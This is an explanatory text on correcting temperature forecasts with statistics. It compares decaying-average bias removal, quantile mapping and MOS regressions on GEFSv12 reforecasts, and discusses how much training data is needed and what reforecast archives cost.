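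## A comparison of correction methods on nineteen years of training data

Kocsis and Baran had only sixty days of forecasts per station, so they could fit only a few coefficients. *Comparing and Combining Deterministic Surface Temperature Postprocessing Methods over the United States* (Hamill, 2021) compares four ways of correcting temperature, using nineteen years of reforecasts from a single version of one model. American developers first used reforecasts to enlarge a MOS sample in 1988, when they reran a model for a single year.

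The forecasts came from version 12 of the American Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS), which went into operation in September 2020. Hamill used only the control run, which started once a day, and took its forecasts of temperature 2 m above the ground every 12 hours from 12 to 120 hours ahead. He used ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis that draws on station reports, for the true temperature. The grid points were half a degree (about 50 km) apart, on land in and around the contiguous United States. He fitted the corrections to data from 2000 to 2018 and scored them on 2019. He ran the calculations on his home computer, so the methods need little computing power once someone else has produced the archive.

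### The four corrections

Let $f_t$ be the raw forecast for date $t$ and $a_t$ the analysed temperature. The decaying average keeps a running estimate of the bias for each grid point and lead time:

$$b_t=(1-\alpha)\,b_{t-1}+\alpha\,(f_t-a_t)$$

Forecasters subtract the latest estimate from the next forecast. This is the simple Kalman filter described earlier with its gain fixed at $\alpha$. It needs no archive because the computer stores only the last estimate. If the random errors are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a random error of 1.5 °C, the standard error is 0.34 °C. If the random error grows to 4 °C at lead times a few days longer, the standard error rises to 0.92 °C, and a smaller $\alpha$ becomes worthwhile. For each lead time, Hamill chose the $\alpha$ that gave the lowest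 error in 2000–2018. The best value was smaller at longer lead times, though the error depended only slightly on the choice.

Quantile mapping, which climate researchers use for simulated rainfall, replaces the forecast with the analysed temperature of the same rank:

$$\hat a=F_a^{-1}\big(F_f(f)\big)$$

Here $F_f(x)$ is the proportion of past forecasts for the time of year that were at or below $x$, and $F_a^{-1}$ converts that proportion into a temperature using the past analyses. Many grid points had distributions far from normal, so Hamill described each distribution with a weighted sum of three normal curves.

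Univariate MOS is linear regression on the forecast temperature alone, $\hat a=c_0+c_1f$. (Hamill's abbreviation for it, uMOS, has nothing to do with Canada's updatable MOS.) His multivariate MOS adds the bias estimates from the other two methods as predictors:

$$\hat a=c_0+c_1f+c_2\,b^{\mathrm{DAV}}+c_3\,b^{\mathrm{QM}}$$

where $b^{\mathrm{DAV}}$ is the decaying average and $b^{\mathrm{QM}}$ is the raw forecast minus the quantile-mapped one. This differs from ordinary MOS, whose extra predictors are other forecast variables such as cloud or thickness. Hamill avoided those because screening might have picked different variables in different regions, which would have made the results harder to interpret.

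Quantile mapping and both regressions were fitted separately for each grid point, lead time and calendar month. Each fit used data from that month and the months before and after it, which gave about 1,700 cases.

The multivariate equation contains the other three corrections as special cases. With the other coefficients zero, $c_1=1$ and $c_2=-1$ give the decaying average, and $c_1=1$ and $c_3=-1$ give quantile mapping. Setting only $c_2=c_3=0$ gives univariate MOS. Least squares therefore cannot do worse than any of them on the development data, and with 1,700 cases for four coefficients, little of that advantage should be due to chance. The decaying average adds information about recent errors. Quantile mapping adds less, because if both distributions are normal, the mapping is a straight line and $b^{\mathrm{QM}}$ duplicates the forecast, so it helps mainly where the mapping is curved.

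### Why quantile mapping keeps the variability

A constructed five-day example shows how the corrections differ. The forecasts are 2 °C too warm on average, vary too much and rank some of the days in the wrong order.

| | Raw forecast (°C) | Observed (°C) | Mean error removed (°C) | Quantile mapping (°C) | Regression (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 12.8 |
| Day 2 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14.4 |
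| Day 3 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 16.0 |
| Day 4 | 21 | 16 | 19 | 18 | 17.6 |
| Day 5 | 24 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 19.2 |
| Standard deviation | 4.24 | 2.83 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 2.26 |
| Typical error | 3.29 | – | 2.61 | 1.79 | 1.70 |

Quantile mapping sorts the forecasts and observations separately, then pairs the coldest forecast with the coldest observation, the second coldest with the second coldest, and so on. The corrected values are the observed temperatures in a different order, so they have the same standard deviation. Because the method does not use which forecast belonged to which day, it cannot measure how much random error the forecasts contain. Regression pairs each forecast with the observation from the same day, and because the correlation between them is 0.8, it reduces the standard deviation of the corrected forecasts to 0.8 times the observed value.

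For normal distributions, quantile mapping gives the regression forecast without the factor $r$ in its slope, which is the same as "inflating" the regression. This gives the forecasts realistic variability, but makes their typical error larger than the regression's by a factor of $\sqrt{2/(1+r)}$. The increase is 1% at a correlation of 0.95, 5% at 0.8 and 12% at 0.6, so it grows with lead time as the correlation falls.

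### Results for 2019

All four methods reduced the error and bias of the raw forecasts. The simplest, the decaying average, produced most of the improvement. It added one to three days of lead time, so a corrected three-day forecast was nearly as good as a raw one-day forecast.

| | Typical error | Average bias | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw forecast | Largest | Largest | Too large in some places, too small in others |
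| Decaying average | Much smaller than raw | Smallest | Similar to raw |
| Quantile mapping | Usually slightly larger than the decaying average | Slightly warm | Close to the analyses |
| Univariate MOS | Smaller than the decaying average beyond about a day and a half | Slightly warm | Reduced |
| Multivariate MOS | Smallest overall | Slightly warm | Reduced |

The regressions had smaller errors than the decaying average despite their larger bias. Their warm bias appeared because the model's errors in 2019 differed somewhat from those of the previous nineteen years, and only the decaying average could adapt to the change. But a small bias adds little to a squared error. If the random error is 2 °C, a bias of 0.3 °C raises the typical error only to 2.02 °C. At short lead times the forecasts contain little random error to damp, which is probably why regression had no advantage there.

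Hamill mainly concludes that a statistical combination of simple methods can outperform each method alone. The multivariate equation had the lowest error, generally in every season, but he describes the improvement as modest. His significance tests compared each method only with the decaying average, so they do not establish that multivariate MOS was better than univariate MOS. He also did not test which of the two added predictors was responsible for the improvement.

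At a grid point near Boulder, Colorado, the regressions' 24-hour corrections swung back and forth from one day to the next in July. Most July forecasts in the development sample were warm, so warm days largely determined the regression line, which fitted the cooler, more scattered days badly. Whenever the model forecast a cool day, the equation raised the forecast temperature. Quantile mapping made only small changes there because the forecast and analysed distributions were almost the same. The decaying average gave the steadiest corrections throughout the year.

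Multivariate MOS reduced the variability most where the weather varied little. Hamill suggests that a forecaster who wants the smallest average error should choose a MOS method, while one who needs to know the size of an unusual warm or cold spell may prefer quantile mapping or the decaying average. The Canadian developers had faced the same choice when they kept perfect prog for its sharpness.

### What the uniform archive could not test

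The model never changed during the test, which removed the main reason for using a method that relies on recent data. After a change, the decaying average would have adjusted within weeks, but the regressions would have adjusted only when someone refitted them. Hamill's ranking therefore applies mainly to services that produce new reforecasts with each new model.

He also verified the forecasts against the ERA5 reanalysis instead of station observations. Each ERA5 value represents a whole grid box, so the test leaves out the narrow valleys and exposed summits where MOS has the most local error to correct. The methods produced single temperatures, not probabilities, and the scores cover one year and one variable. He did not test conventional MOS with ten or more screened predictors.

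### How many years are enough?

Earlier reforecast studies varied the length of the training sample. Hagedorn, Hamill and Whitaker (2008), in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part I*, applied EMOS to temperature forecasts at 439 North American stations. ECMWF had rerun its 2005 ensemble once a week for the autumns of 1982 to 2001. The five weeks around each date gave about 100 training cases. For autumn 2005, they compared equations fitted to this sample with equations fitted to the previous 30 days.

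At short lead times, the two samples improved the ECMWF forecasts about equally. As lead time increased, the long sample did better. Hagedorn and colleagues give three reasons. The errors available for correcting a ten-day forecast are at least ten days old, and the weather may have changed since. Random error is also a larger part of the total at long lead times, which makes the bias harder to estimate. Finally, the correlation between errors on successive days rose with lead time from about 0.2 to 0.5, so 30 days were equivalent to about 20 independent cases at short lead times but only 10 at long ones.

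The second and third reasons together have a large effect. The table is based on the assumptions that the random error is 2 °C at short lead times and 5 °C at ten days, and that the weekly cases are independent.

| | Standard error of the bias, 30 days | Standard error of the bias, 100 weekly cases |
|---|---|---|
| Short lead time | 0.45 °C | 0.20 °C |
| Ten days | 1.58 °C | 0.50 °C |

The tie at short lead times may understate the value of the long sample. ECMWF started the reforecasts and the 2005 forecasts from analyses made by different methods, so their biases may have differed slightly. Training on recent days also has the benefit that the ground was in a similar state to now, and Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that adding soil moisture as a predictor would give a long sample some of the same benefit.

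Subtracting the average error accounted for 60 to 80% of the improvement in the ECMWF forecasts. This supports Neilley and Hanson's claim that removing the bias provides most of the benefit, although the remaining 20 to 40% is not negligible. The same study corrected reforecasts from a 1998 version of the American global model. That model's raw ensemble was no better than climatology and often worse, but after correction it beat the raw ECMWF ensemble, even though the ECMWF model was seven years newer and had a much finer grid.

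Wilks and Hamill (2007), in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*, used the same 1998 model to forecast daily maximum and minimum temperatures at 19 American stations, up to 14 days ahead. They fitted equations to the last 45 days and to 1, 2, 5, 15 and 25 years of data. Using 15 or 25 years gained about one day of lead time over using one or two, with very little difference between 15 and 25. The last 45 days did about as well as one year. The length of the sample mattered more than the choice among the better methods, and it also affected which of them did best. EMOS had better overall scores than regression with a constant variance when fitted to 25 years of data, but worse scores when fitted to one year, because its extra coefficients fitted noise.

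They meant the 45-day version to imitate continuously updated systems such as Canada's UMOS. But UMOS aims for about 300 cases, so the 45-day version imitates it poorly and is closer to model output calibration, which uses two to four weeks.

Some methods are practical only with a long archive. Hamill and Whitaker (2007), in *Ensemble Calibration of 500-hPa Geopotential Height and 850-hPa and 2-m Temperatures*, searched 25 years for the 20 or 50 past forecasts closest to the current one, and used the temperatures that had followed them as a new ensemble. Three-day forecasts made this way were about as skilful as one-day forecasts with only the bias removed. A month of data would contain hardly any close matches. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008), in *Calibration of Probabilistic ECMWF and GFS Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts Using Reforecasts*, report that large samples also help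 precipitation forecasts but are not needed for short-range temperature forecasts.

### What a reforecast archive costs

*GEFSv12 Reforecast Dataset for Supporting Subseasonal and Hydrometeorological Applications* (Guan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes the archive behind Hamill's comparison, which contains 31 years of reforecasts, from 1989 to 2019. To save computing, Guan and colleagues ran five members a day out to 16 days, and eleven members out to 35 days on Wednesdays, compared with 31 members in the operational ensemble. The part from 2000 onwards still comes to about 43,000 model runs, which together simulate roughly as many days of weather as the operational ensemble does in a year.

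Each run also needs a starting state, preferably from the same system that starts the real forecasts. Hamill, Whitaker and colleagues (2022), in *The Reanalysis for the Global Ensemble Forecast System, Version 12*, produced these states for 2000–2019 by dividing the period into five parts and processing them in parallel. Each part took about a year on about 1,000 processor cores, even at half the operational resolution. They discarded the first year of each part because soil moisture takes that long to settle. Partway through, they found that migrating birds had contaminated some of the radar winds. Starting again was impractical, so they left those winds out from then on.

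Skipping days is the easiest way to save computing. If errors on successive days have a correlation of 0.5 that fades steadily with time, 100 consecutive days hold about as much information as 33 independent cases. Running only every fifth day gives 20 cases that hold about as much as 19 independent ones, which is more than half the information for a fifth of the computing. When the archive was being planned, Hamill, Alcott and colleagues proposed in *A recommended reforecast configuration for the NCEP GEFS* running five members twice a day on every fifth day for 20 years, which would have added about 50% to the ensemble's computing. For the separate single-run global model, they asked for at least two years of past forecasts.

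Reforecasts can be inconsistent over time even when the model is fixed. The previous GEFS reforecasts all used the 2012 model, but their starting states came from a reanalysis until early 2011 and from the changing operational system afterwards. Hamill (2017), in *Changes in the Systematic Errors of Global Reforecasts*, found that after the switch, warm-season dew points in the starting states over the central United States rose by 1 to 3 °C relative to a stable reanalysis. The 80th percentile of the energy available to thunderstorms in spring rose from 800 to about 2,100 joules per kilogram. The effect was strong in one-day forecasts and had mostly disappeared by day five. Rainfall forecasts showed no obvious change.

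Hamill therefore recommends producing a new archive after a major model change has proved stable, not just before one. He also proposes that weather services consider an upgrade's effect on the corrected forecasts before adopting it, and reject some changes that reduce the raw error slightly but shift the bias a lot.
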